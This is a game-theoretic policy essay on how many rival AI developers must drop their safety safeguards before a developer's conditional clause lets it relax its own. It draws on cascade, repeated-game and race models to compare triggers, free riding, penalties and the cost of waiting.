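Whether a developer's safeguards have lapsed may be a matter of opinion. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes two models released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a test of hacking ability in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered nothing under it. A rival could have reported this as a lapse. Anthropic could have replied that it had not abandoned any promise, and that the lack of a threshold does not prove a lack of safeguards.

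Many changes are also gradual and poorly announced. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% of them even in general terms. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because AI models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. An observer who counted every weakened commitment as a lapse would find lapses almost everywhere, while one who relied on announcements would miss many of them. The 10% in the calculation could therefore be far too low or too high, depending on what counts as a lapse.

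Unlike false lapses, hidden ones can delay a cascade. Granovetter notes that when people conceal what they have done, others may not realize that their thresholds have been reached, and so do not act. But the hidden lapses may then come to light together.

### When rivals lapse for the same reason

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these calculations. Granovetter borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. They are hardly responding to one another at all.

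Several kinds of events could put pressure on every AI developer's safeguards at once. In a price war, every company would have a reason to cut the computing it uses for monitoring and filters. If one company suddenly took a long lead, its rivals would be tempted to shorten their testing. A government can also change every company's position in a day. An executive order of January 2025 revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that this loosened an outside constraint on all the laboratories. Governments can also encourage stronger safeguards. The White House accord drew safety commitments from six companies at once, though Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it carries no penalties.

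Suppose a common shock has a 5% chance of happening each year and raises every rival's chance of lapsing to 60%. To keep each rival's average at 10%, its chance in a year without a shock has to fall to about 7.4%, because 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.074 is about 0.1. Three or more of the five rivals lapse in 68% of shock years but in only 0.36% of other years. The overall chance that three or more lapse in a given year is 0.05 × 0.68 + 0.95 × 0.0036, or about 3.8%.

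| Lapses required | Chance in a year, independent rivals | Chance in a year, with the common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 35% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.8% |

Each rival is as reliable on average as before, but lapses now tend to happen together. A single-lapse trigger is met slightly less often, and a three-lapse trigger more than four times as often. Requiring two lapses instead of one still cuts the chance of release by about three quarters. Requiring three instead of two now cuts it by little more than half, a much smaller reduction than under independence. Common shocks therefore weaken the case for requiring a third lapse much more than the case for requiring a second.

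More than 90% of the years with three lapses are shock years. In those years the holder is probably under the same pressure as its rivals, so a clause with a high number releases it just when it is most tempted to relax. If the shock is a binding government order to drop a safeguard, the number in the clause hardly matters.

### Punishment that spreads by design

Economists have studied cascades as a way to sustain cooperation. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can keep cooperating even if its members know only what has happened to them personally. In the basic game, an even number of players form random pairs in each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + *g*, and the cooperator loses *l*. Players don't know whom they are facing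 or what has happened in other pairs.

In Kandori's model, players cannot single out a cheat, so they punish everyone. Each player cooperates until someone defects against them, then defects in every later round. A cheat gains *g* once, but the victim starts defecting against others, who do the same, until someone defects against the cheat. Among six players, everyone could be defecting after as few as three rounds. If players care enough about the future, this prospect deters cheating, and strangers cooperate without names, records or courts.

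It is hard to make players carry out the threat, because a victim might prefer not to, as Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*. Someone cheated in the first round thinks few others have started defecting, and by continuing to cooperate they can slow the spread of defection and protect their future earnings. Kandori's solution requires *l*, the loss from cooperating with a defector, to be large enough to outweigh this benefit, and in big groups it has to be implausibly large. A single mistake also ends cooperation for good.

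Glenn Ellison softened the punishment in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round the players see a random number, which tells them whether to continue any punishment (with probability *q*) or to forgive everything and start again. Let *f*(*k*) be a player's expected future payoff when *k* others have turned, and δ the weight that players give to the next round relative to the present one. Ellison chooses *q* so that

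(1 − δ)*g* = δ*q*[*f*(0) − *f*(1)].

The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss from turning the first victim into a defector. At this value of *q*, a player who has seen no defection has nothing to gain by defecting first. Once a player has seen a defection, they gain by joining in, because each additional defector makes less difference when others are already spreading defection. If players are patient enough, this works for any *g* and *l*, even when they make rare, independent mistakes.

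Amnesties work less well when some players never cooperate. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) reports that if each player has even a small fixed chance of being a permanent defector, cooperation among anonymous players almost disappears as the population grows, however patient the others are. Six companies are not a large population, but an industry with one developer whose number is 0 has a similar problem, because that developer lapses again after every amnesty.

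Errors do harm even without such players. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) studied a large community in which a joint project can fail even though both partners did their part. The best strategies they found punish a failure only some of the time. Defection still spreads to innocent players, so a community loses more from these errors than two permanent partners do.

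Six developers with single-lapse triggers are close to Kandori's original design. The threat of retaliation may discourage a first lapse, but one error can set off that retaliation, and nothing in the design brings the safeguards back. Ellison's amnesty and a higher number both make the punishment milder, but every lapse still risks some punishment under an amnesty, while the first lapse draws none under a two-lapse trigger. In these games only the players suffer when cooperation breaks down, but when developers retaliate by dropping safeguards, much of the danger falls on the public.

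### Where a handful of companies differs from a crowd

Acemoglu and Wolitzky observe in *Sustaining Cooperation* that contagion suits large groups with poor information, while small groups whose members can see one another's conduct can punish or exclude an offender directly. Frontier developers know a fair amount about one another, and one that can identify which company lapsed can respond without weakening safeguards that protect everybody.

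A person in Granovetter's square reacts only to the number of people already rioting, but a company can also anticipate who will join next. A developer with five rivals can foresee that relaxing its safeguards would lead two more to relax theirs, and may hold back for that reason. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that watch each other and share the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low the firms race, and when it is high they pace themselves. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The threat of racing later can support restraint now. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

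Responses among a few rivals can also be partial. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, when one slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others slow only part of the way. Developers can also reverse course, which the simplest version of Granovetter's model does not allow, and they sometimes follow one another towards more caution. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step.

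Some rivals also carry more weight than others. Granovetter shows how this could change a result with an example in which friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting and would stay out if everyone counted equally. But if 15 of that person's 20 friends are among the rioters, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. A developer might likewise react to its closest competitor and ignore a distant one.

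Cascades are also hard to forecast in small groups. Macy and Evtushenko modelled groups of different sizes in which people occasionally acted against their thresholds. In every run with 1,000 people, everyone soon joined. In groups of 10, the share that joined still varied widely after 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Macy and Evtushenko attribute this partly to the luck of who happens to be in a small group. Luck matters with six developers too. If we drew each developer's threshold at random from 0 to 5, nobody would lapse in 33% of cases, all six would in 36%, and some but not all would in the rest. A new chief executive or a revised clause at one company could move the industry from one of these outcomes to another.

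## If one lapse brings no response, what stops a developer from lapsing alone?

A developer that relaxes its safeguards only after two rivals have lapsed does nothing when one does. This stops a cascade, but it is also the main objection to multi-rival triggers. If all six developers use them, any one can drop its safeguards and expect the other five to keep theirs. Whether that temptation ruins the arrangement depends on how much safeguards cost, how much developers benefit from one another's safeguards, and how much they care about the future.

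### What a developer gains by lapsing

Suppose each developer that still maintains its safeguards (a "keeper") gives all *n* developers, including itself, a benefit of *a* per round. The benefit might be a lower risk of a disaster that would harm them all or lead governments to shut the industry down. Maintaining safeguards also reduces a keeper's own payoff by *c* per round, through computing expenses, delay and lost customers. With *j* keepers, each keeper gets *aj* − *c* and each lapsed developer gets *aj*, which is 0 if everyone lapses.

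Assume that *c* is greater than *a* but less than *an*. A keeper that lapses saves *c* and loses only its own contribution of *a*, so it gains *c* − *a* whatever the others do. Yet everyone is better off if all keep their safeguards than if none do, because *an* is greater than *c*. If a safeguard is worth more to its owner than it costs, the owner has reason to keep it regardless of rivals and needs no clause. Monitoring that stops a company's own models from breaking out during tests may be one such safeguard.

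With illustrative values of *n* = 6, *a* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, each developer gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 if all six keep their safeguards. If one lapses, it gets 5 and the other five get 2.5 each. In a single round, every developer would therefore lapse, and all would get 0.

Only the prospect of later rounds can stop a developer from lapsing alone. A round is the time rivals need to notice a lapse and respond to it. As before, the discount factor δ is the weight a developer gives to the next round.

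### Why full compliance fails when every clause tolerates a lapse

If all six have single-lapse triggers, a defector gets 5 for one round and 0 from then on. A developer that cares enough about the future will prefer 3.5 in every round.

Now suppose every developer's clause is "hold while at least five of the six keep". If one developer lapses, the other five still keep, so nobody responds. The lapsing developer gets 5 in every round instead of 3.5, so it does better by lapsing however patient it is. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no developer can gain by changing only its own conduct.

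In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor (1987) studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players. Each player cooperates in the first round and continues as long as a set number of others cooperated in the previous round. Taylor proved that if every player's rule tolerates one defector, universal cooperation is never an equilibrium, whatever the payoffs and however patient the players. It is also not an equilibrium if exactly one player insists on unanimity, because that player can defect and nobody else will react.

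The proof assumes that players care only about their own payoffs, that the only consequences a defector faces come from the other players' rules, and that players can change course immediately. Taylor expected delays to make cooperation harder, because a defector keeps its advantage until the others react.

### Groups in which every keeper is needed

Although six tolerant developers cannot all remain keepers, some of them can. Suppose exactly *m* developers keep their safeguards, each only as long as all *m* do, while the rest never keep theirs. If any one of the *m* lapses, the others see only *m* − 1 keepers and relax in the next round, so each keeper is pivotal to the arrangement.

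A keeper that stays gets *am* − *c* in every round, which is worth (*am* − *c*)/(1 − δ) in total. One that lapses gets *a*(*m* − 1) once and then nothing. Staying is at least as good if

*am* − *c* ≥ (1 − δ)*a*(*m* − 1),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*a*(*m* − 1)).

The numerator is the immediate gain from lapsing. The denominator is the benefit a keeper receives from the other keepers, which it loses if they relax. This is the form Taylor's more general condition takes with the payoffs used here.

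| Keepers required (*m*) | Lapses that release a keeper | Each keeper gets | Each free rider gets | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | no free riders | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 2 | none |

Responding only after two lapses instead of one requires slightly more patience, as the minimum δ rises from 0.3 to 0.375, but it lets one developer free ride permanently. The six developers' payoffs total 21 when all keep their safeguards, 17.5 when five do, and 0 after a collapse, so on these numbers a free rider is a much smaller loss than a cascade.

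A higher trigger works only if developers are more patient, and AI developers may not be patient enough. If a developer thinks there is a 40% chance in each round that the race will end before the next one, its δ is at most 0.6. At that level, a group of four could still keep its safeguards, but a group of three could not. If rivals take two rounds to react instead of one, the lowest workable δ rises to the square root of the figure in the table, from 0.3 to 0.55 for a group of six and from 0.75 to 0.87 for a group of three.

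The developers may also disagree about who gets to free-ride. Five keepers can be chosen from six developers in six ways, and three keepers in 20 ways. Every developer would rather be outside the group than in it, provided that the group forms. Taylor compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to commit first and leave the other to give way. An AI developer might announce that it will never adopt some expensive safeguard, expecting its rivals to adopt it instead. If two developers do this when the others can tolerate only one, the group collapses.

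Some writers have predicted a chaotic scramble in such situations. Taylor thought the model couldn't support a conclusion that firm, because it doesn't describe how players commit themselves. If enough players dislike risk, a group of keepers might still form.

### The smallest viable group

The table stops working at two keepers because two developers cannot give each other enough benefit to cover their costs. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, treated this limit as a basic feature of any many-person prisoner's dilemma and defined it as the smallest number of cooperators who are each better off than if everybody had defected. Here it is three, the smallest *m* for which *am* exceeds *c*.

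A natural trigger, based on Schelling's number, is to relax only when fewer than three developers still keep their safeguards. With six developers, that means after four rivals have lapsed. As long as three or more keep their safeguards, they are better off than if they all relaxed, though they may resent the free riders. Once only two are left, each would be better off if both relaxed.

Setting the trigger at the fourth lapse also makes the threat to relax believable. Under single-lapse triggers, five keepers must each give up 2.5 a round to punish one defector, so they would share an interest in forgiving it and amending their clauses, and the defector might count on that. The two keepers left after a fourth lapse have no such reason to keep their safeguards. But this trigger does nothing to discourage the first lapse. It begins to deter only when three keepers are left, and each of them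 then gets only 0.5 a round, so they have little to lose.

The smallest viable group may also change as companies enter the industry. Schelling observed that when several shipowners build a lighthouse, the number needed to share the cost does not depend on how many others use the light. In whaling, however, enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless for any number of others. Misuse filters resemble restraint in whaling, since a few capable models without filters can undo much of what the rest achieve. For filters, drafters should therefore count the developers that lapse rather than those that keep theirs. With six developers, "hold while three keep" and "relax after four lapses" both tolerate three lapses. If a seventh developer enters, the first rule tolerates four lapses, while the second still tolerates only three.

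### Mixing strict and tolerant clauses

Taylor's result allows full compliance when only some developers insist on unanimity. Suppose three of the six will relax their safeguards if any rival does, and the other three promise to keep theirs whatever happens. If one of the strict developers lapses, the other two strict ones follow, but the remaining three don't. The first to lapse gets 5 for one round and 3 in each round afterwards, against 3.5 a round for complying, so it will comply if its δ is at least 0.75. A developer that broke its unconditional promise would lose more, because all three strict developers would respond.

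With only two strict developers, one of them could lapse, lose the other's contribution and still get 4 in every later round. Each unconditional promise helps the public but also makes lapsing more attractive to every other developer. Schelling noted a related effect, that a group of committed cooperators can be too large. If three developers commit themselves, the other three can still gain by making their own pact, which would raise each one's payoff from 3 to 3.5. If four commit, the other two have no reason to join, because doing so would lower their payoffs from 4 to 3.5.

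The tolerant developers could protect themselves by promising to hold only until four rivals have lapsed. If a strict developer lapsed, the three tolerant ones would still keep their safeguards. But if a tolerant developer lapsed, the three strict ones would follow, and the last two would then be free to relax as well. A mixed industry therefore limits some cascades but not all of them. It also requires some developers to accept the tolerant role, which is the worse one after a strict developer lapses, because each tolerant keeper then gets 0.5 while its lapsed rivals get 3.

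### When developers are unsure who is keeping

A developer can be pivotal even without the threat of retaliation if the benefit appears only when enough people take part. Keeping a dangerous technique secret, for example, may require every company that knows it to stay silent. In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed a game in which each player decides whether to make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good only if enough players contribute. They found an efficient equilibrium in which exactly the required number contribute, because anyone who withdrew would lose the good for everyone and anyone who joined would waste a contribution.

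This equilibrium can hold even if players are impatient, but they must coordinate on who contributes. Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied equilibria in which players contribute only with some probability. Refunding contributions when the attempt fails can support equilibria in which more players are expected to contribute. A clause that releases a developer when too few others keep their safeguards resembles a refund, although the developer can't recover what it has already given up.

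Uncertainty about who else will contribute weakens the incentive most when the requirement is neither very low nor very high. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calculated the chance that one player's contribution decides the outcome. If a good requires *k* of *n* players and each of the others cooperates with probability *p*, that chance is

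C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*^(*k* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose *k* − 1 cooperators from the other players. Cooperation can survive only if the chance is at least as large as the cost of contributing, measured as a share of the good's value to one player.

In a group of six, the highest possible chance that one player's cooperation is pivotal, meaning that the group succeeds only if that player cooperates, is 100% when all six must cooperate, 41% when five must, and 35% when three or four must. Excusing the first player therefore causes the biggest drop. In the calculation about cascades, the same change, requiring a second lapse, also brought most of the improvement in resistance. De Jaegher assumes that players meet in random groups drawn from a large population. Six companies that watch one another can learn whether they are pivotal,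 so their incentives to cooperate should weaken less, except where lapses stay hidden.

### Which rules survive in competition with others

Another branch of the theory drops the assumption that players calculate. It models a population whose members follow many different rules, and the rules with higher payoffs become more common. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson applied this approach to repeated group dilemmas in 1988. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), the result was that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten unless the members are very closely related.

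Part of the difficulty is finding like-minded partners. If half the population are strict reciprocators and groups of six form at random, a strict reciprocator has only a 1 in 32 chance of being grouped with five others like itself. If it tolerates one defector, its chance of finding enough reciprocators rises to 6 in 32, but it may then have to accept a free rider. But six developers are below the limit of ten, and they can negotiate instead of waiting for like-minded partners.

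In *Emergence Of Fairness In Repeated Group Interactions* (2012), Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues studied tolerance by pitting unconditional defectors against players who cooperate only if at least *M* members of the group did so in the previous round. Cooperation could spread, though it often rose and fell in cycles. For a given group size, one value of *M* promoted cooperation most. This gives some support for choosing a threshold deliberately instead of defaulting to unanimity, but the best value depended on the dilemma, so it can't be applied directly to AI companies.

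A stricter rule does better when more kinds of rule compete. In *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) allowed every rule that depends on how many members cooperated in the previous round, which makes 256 rules for a group of six. The most successful pattern was to cooperate only after a unanimous round, whether everyone had cooperated or everyone had defected. When everyone follows it and one member lapses, all of them defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

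In the six-developer example, a defector gains 1.5 now and loses 3.5 in the next round, so this rule works if δ × 3.5 is at least 1.5, which means δ must be at least about 0.43. A permanent collapse deters defectors whose δ is as low as 0.3, so limiting the punishment to one round gives up little deterrence. This is a good argument for pairing a single-lapse trigger with a brief relaxation that expires automatically.

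Pinheiro and colleagues assumed, however, that everyone can switch back at once and that a bad round does no lasting damage. A company can restore its filters but cannot recall published model weights. If one rival never cooperated, the other five would also turn their safeguards on and off in alternate rounds. The main simulations also used a mild dilemma, in which contributors got back 85% of what they put in, compared with 40% in the example here.

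Mistakes also change which rule does best. In groups of five, when players did the opposite of what they intended more than about 10% of the time, the successful rules no longer required complete unanimity. This favours relaxing safeguards only when several rivals do, if developers often break their own rules by accident. The simulations did not cover players misreading what others had done, which is probably the more common problem among AI companies.

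Recovery can also depend on who made the mistake. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) constructed a rule that punishes defection, accepts punishment for the player's own mistakes and returns to cooperation when it can. A player who uses it never ends up behind the others. With *n* players, the rule requires a memory of 2*n* − 1 rounds, or 11 rounds for six developers. A clause that complicated would be hard for rivals to read correctly.

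### Other ways to deter a lone defector

A lapse can be punished without other developers lowering their own safeguards. Taylor thought that groups of intermediate size would often need sanctions beyond the threat to stop cooperating, and that these need not come from a central authority. Customers could leave the developer that lapsed, employees could resign, regulators could fine it, or other developers could stop sharing information with it.

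In the model, a developer that lapses alone gains *c* − *a*, or 1.5, in every round if its rivals tolerate the lapse. Such a penalty deters it only if it takes away at least that much per round. A one-time fine must outweigh all the future gains, which are worth 15 to a developer with a δ of 0.9. Under single-lapse triggers, smaller penalties could still help deter a lapse by adding to the threat of collapse.

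Customers might or might not deter a lapse. A hospital or bank might leave a careless supplier, but users might welcome the lapse if a filter had been blocking their harmless requests.

Employees may be a more reliable deterrent. A company that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers could lose more from their departure than it saves on safeguards. But the employees' petition for a slowdown is weak evidence that they would leave, since they give up much less by signing than by resigning. Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from people who chose his company, who may not be typical.

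Regulators can punish a developer for lapsing, but only if the lapse breaks a rule. California's law makes it risky for a developer to openly breach its published framework, but does less to deter one that amends its framework first.

Withholding information has an advantage over the other penalties because the keepers control it themselves. Suppose each keeper's contribution of 1 includes a part *e* that it can reserve for other keepers, such as warnings about attacks or methods for detecting misuse. A lone defector then loses 5*e* per round. If *e* is at least 0.3, this loss cancels its gain of 1.5, so it no longer benefits from lapsing alone. A second defector would lose only 4*e*, because fewer keepers remain to exclude it. Exclusion is therefore strongest against the first lapse, which a multi-rival trigger does not deter.

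Theorists have studied the more drastic step of expelling a defector from the group. Expulsion also hurts the remaining members if they don't want a smaller group, which makes the threat less believable. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expulsion can still sustain cooperation, even when the game has a known last round. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, everyone defects in every round.

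AI developers can exclude a rival from their own arrangements, but not from the market. If a company that has dropped its filters also stops receiving warnings about attacks, it becomes more dangerous to everyone, including the developers that excluded it. Developers that kept their safeguards could still send the rival urgent safety warnings and withhold help that mainly lowers its costs, but the penalty would then be smaller.

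All of these penalties require someone to discover the lapse. They also work poorly against a company that has few outside ties, operates beyond the regulator's reach or never received the shared information. If other developers respond only when several rivals lapse, such a company can lapse first without penalty.

### Whether relaxation punishes anyone

A single-lapse trigger may not deter that company either. In the model, developers punish a defector by withdrawing benefits it values. The defector loses *a* for each rival that relaxes its safeguards, but this loss is serious only if the defector cares about the risks those safeguards reduce.

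Suppose one of the six developers values each keeper's contribution at 0.3 instead of 1, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. With full compliance it gets 6 × 0.3 − 2.5, or −0.7. It would prefer that nobody keep any safeguards and everyone get 0, so the threat of a general collapse cannot restrain it, however patient it is. The threat can work only if the developer values each contribution at more than 2.5/6, or about 0.42. A developer that values the contributions less is more likely to lapse first, and the threat is less likely to deter it.

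The threat could still work if the defector wanted a commercial lead more than it feared a disaster, because rivals that relaxed their safeguards would take some of that lead away. The model leaves out this kind of competition. If the defector is indifferent to the risk and would not lose much commercially, each of the other five loses 2.5 a round by carrying out the threat, without changing what the defector does.

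## How much ground does a developer lose while it waits for more rivals to lapse?

In the public-good model, a rival that relaxes its safeguards hurts the developers that keep theirs only because it stops contributing to the public good. Real rivals also compete for customers, researchers and influence, and one that relaxes its safeguards can use the time it saves to get ahead. The best argument for a low threshold is that if a developer's clause requires several lapses, a rival may overtake it before the clause lets it respond.

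### The argument from being outcompeted

Anthropic fears that if it paused for safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Who Can Say No?* adds that a lone pause might waste years of effort and lose a leading position without making anyone safer. Debt makes falling behind more dangerous, because a company that slips still has to pay for its chips. The same paper cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them multi-year.

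A developer would lose more influence the further it fell behind. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei maintained in October that leading by example works only for a company at the frontier. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei adds that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't the leader. Anthropic would therefore lose some influence if it slipped from first place to second, and much more if it dropped out of the frontier.

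A developer that keeps its safeguards alone can still make the world safer, at least if each developer's own models add to the danger. In Gan's model of three racing laboratories, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 57% if one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly, and to 6% if all three do. One laboratory slowing alone therefore achieves about a quarter of the reduction that all three would achieve together. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

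### A race won by skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure on a careful developer as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

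Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se* to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Six teams choose 1/6, and it is 83%.

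Adding competitors also increases the danger when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then wins, and it can keep its safety level as high as its lead divided by *e* without losing. With more teams, the runner-up tends to be closer, so the average lead falls from a third of µ with two teams to a seventh of µ with six.

There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win against many opponents. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Gan also finds that adding laboratories makes each one race harder, but this need not hold if each laboratory brings a fixed danger of its own.

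These results concern how many competitors there are, not how many have lapsed. But we can apply the same scoring rule to six developers that all start at full safety, with µ at 1. A lapse means cutting safety to 0.5. Each developer starts with a 17% chance of winning.

| Rivals that have lapsed | Holder's chance of winning if it keeps / relaxes | Chance of disaster if it keeps / relaxes | Relaxing pays if *e* is above |
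|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% / 44% | 33% / 44% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.9% / 32% | 44% / 48% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.3% / 25% | 48% / 49% | 0.11 |

Most of a keeper's loss comes from the first lapse, which cuts its chance of winning by ten percentage points. The second cuts it by about four more. This favours relaxing after a single lapse, but doing so also adds the most danger, 11 points compared with 4 for relaxing after the second. A developer with an *e* of 0.5 would relax after one lapse, and one with an *e* of 0.3 would wait for two. A developer that mainly wants someone to succeed safely can therefore wait for more lapses than one that mainly wants to win.

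The table also depends heavily on µ. If capability varies five times as widely, the first lapse reduces the chance of a developer that keeps its safeguards only from 17% to 15%, and relaxing is never worthwhile, for any value of *e* or number of lapsed rivals. How much a developer loses by waiting therefore depends on whether skipping safeguards matters more than differences in talent, ideas and chips. The calculation assumes that no other developer responds when this one relaxes, which makes relaxing look better than it is.

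### How long the wait lasts

Suppose one of a developer's five rivals has lapsed, and each of the other four lapses at a rate of 0.1 a year. Their combined rate is 0.4 a year, so the second lapse comes after 1/0.4 = 2.5 years on average. In that time, the developer loses 1.5 months of progress if safeguards slow its work by 5%, or 6 months if they slow it by 20%. It loses much more if it waits for three or more rivals to lapse, partly because each lapse leaves fewer rivals that could lapse next.

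| Lapse that releases the holder | Average wait after the first lapse | Progress lost at 5% | Progress lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 months | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| Third | 70 months | 3.5 months | 14 months |
| Fourth | 130 months | 6.5 months | 26 months |

The wait could be much longer than average. There is a 30% chance that the second lapse has still not come after three years.

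If the first lapse puts pressure on everyone and raises each remaining rival's lapse rate to 0.5 per year, the average wait for the second is only half a year. A developer that keeps its safeguards during that time loses about nine days of progress at 5% and a little over a month at 20%. Waiting for a second lapse therefore loses little ground when one lapse makes others more likely, but much more when a defector gains ground for years and nobody follows it.

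A developer that keeps its safeguards can lose some ground and stay ahead if it starts with a lead. If it is three months ahead of the rival that lapsed and works 5% more slowly, the rival needs 60 months to catch up. At the original rate of 0.1, there is an 86% chance that a second rival lapses before then. If the developer works 20% more slowly, the first rival catches up in 15 months, and the chance falls to 39%.

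A developer that is losing ground may relax its safeguards before as many rivals have lapsed as its policy requires. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind drove them toward unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards and published policies. Still, a developer gains little by promising to wait for several rivals to lapse if it expects to break that promise once it falls behind.

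### When each lapsed rival hurts the keepers

We can add this competitive loss to the public-good model. Suppose each lapsed rival costs every keeper an amount *d* per round in customers and influence. With *j* keepers among *n* developers, each keeper gets

*aj* − *c* − *d*(*n* − *j*).

If everyone lapses, nobody has an advantage and the payoff is still 0. Keepers are therefore better off than after a general collapse if *j* is greater than (*c* + *dn*)/(*a* + *d*), and the smallest viable group is this threshold rounded up. With the earlier values of *n* = 6, *a* = 1 and *c* = 2.5, setting *d* to 0.5 gives a threshold of 5.5/1.5, or about 3.7. The smallest viable group rises from three to four, so the holder should relax after the third lapse instead of the fourth.

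| Loss per lapsed rival (*d*) | Smallest viable group | Relax after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | 3 | 4 lapses |
| 0.17 to 0.75 | 4 | 3 lapses |
| 0.75 to 2.5 | 5 | 2 lapses |
| Above 2.5 | 6 | 1 lapse |

This reasoning supports relaxing safeguards after one rival lapses only if each developer that keeps its safeguards loses more than 2.5 a round to that rival. On these numbers, that is more than it loses by keeping the safeguards. A dominant rival might cause a loss that large, but a minor one would not.

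Competitive loss also makes developers more tempted to follow a lapse than to start one. The first to lapse gains 1.5 in that round, as before. The second gains 2, because it also escapes the loss of 0.5 that the first was causing it. Keepers then need more patience to hold together. The lowest workable discount factor for a group of *m* becomes

δ ≥ (*c* − *a* + *d*(*n* − *m*)) / (*a*(*m* − 1)).

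When *d* is 0.5, the δ needed rises from 0.375 to 0.5 for a group of five and from 0.5 to 0.83 for a group of four, but stays at 0.3 for a group of six. At a δ of 0.6, as in the earlier example of a race that might soon end, a group of five can keep its safeguards but a group of four cannot, even though four is the smallest viable group. For developers this impatient, the second lapse is a better trigger than the third.

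### What safeguards cost in practice

Nobody has published a figure for how much a full set of safeguards slows a frontier developer. The available evidence covers single measures, and some of it comes from companies that benefit from making their sacrifices look large.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos models is the clearest case. The company had the models in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks and made them generally available. Amodei wrote that this probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin reported. By October, Anthropic was warning that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The wait therefore took up about half of the eight months before a Chinese model came close in that one skill.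 Amodei also said that rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biology filters when selling against it.

How much ground Anthropic loses through the training delay in November is harder to judge. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if its security and alignment work is not ready. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work. Six weeks is about 12% of a year. But Lifland, whose group, the AI Futures Project, models AI progress, estimates that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is so small partly because the company's other research continues during the delay.

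The two figures measure different things, since a company can lose customers during a six-week product delay even if its research has barely slowed. Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial may be fair for a developer that fears losing sales. Lifland's figure matters more if the developer fears that a careless rival will reach dangerous capabilities first, and it implies that this particular safeguard slowed the company's research very little.

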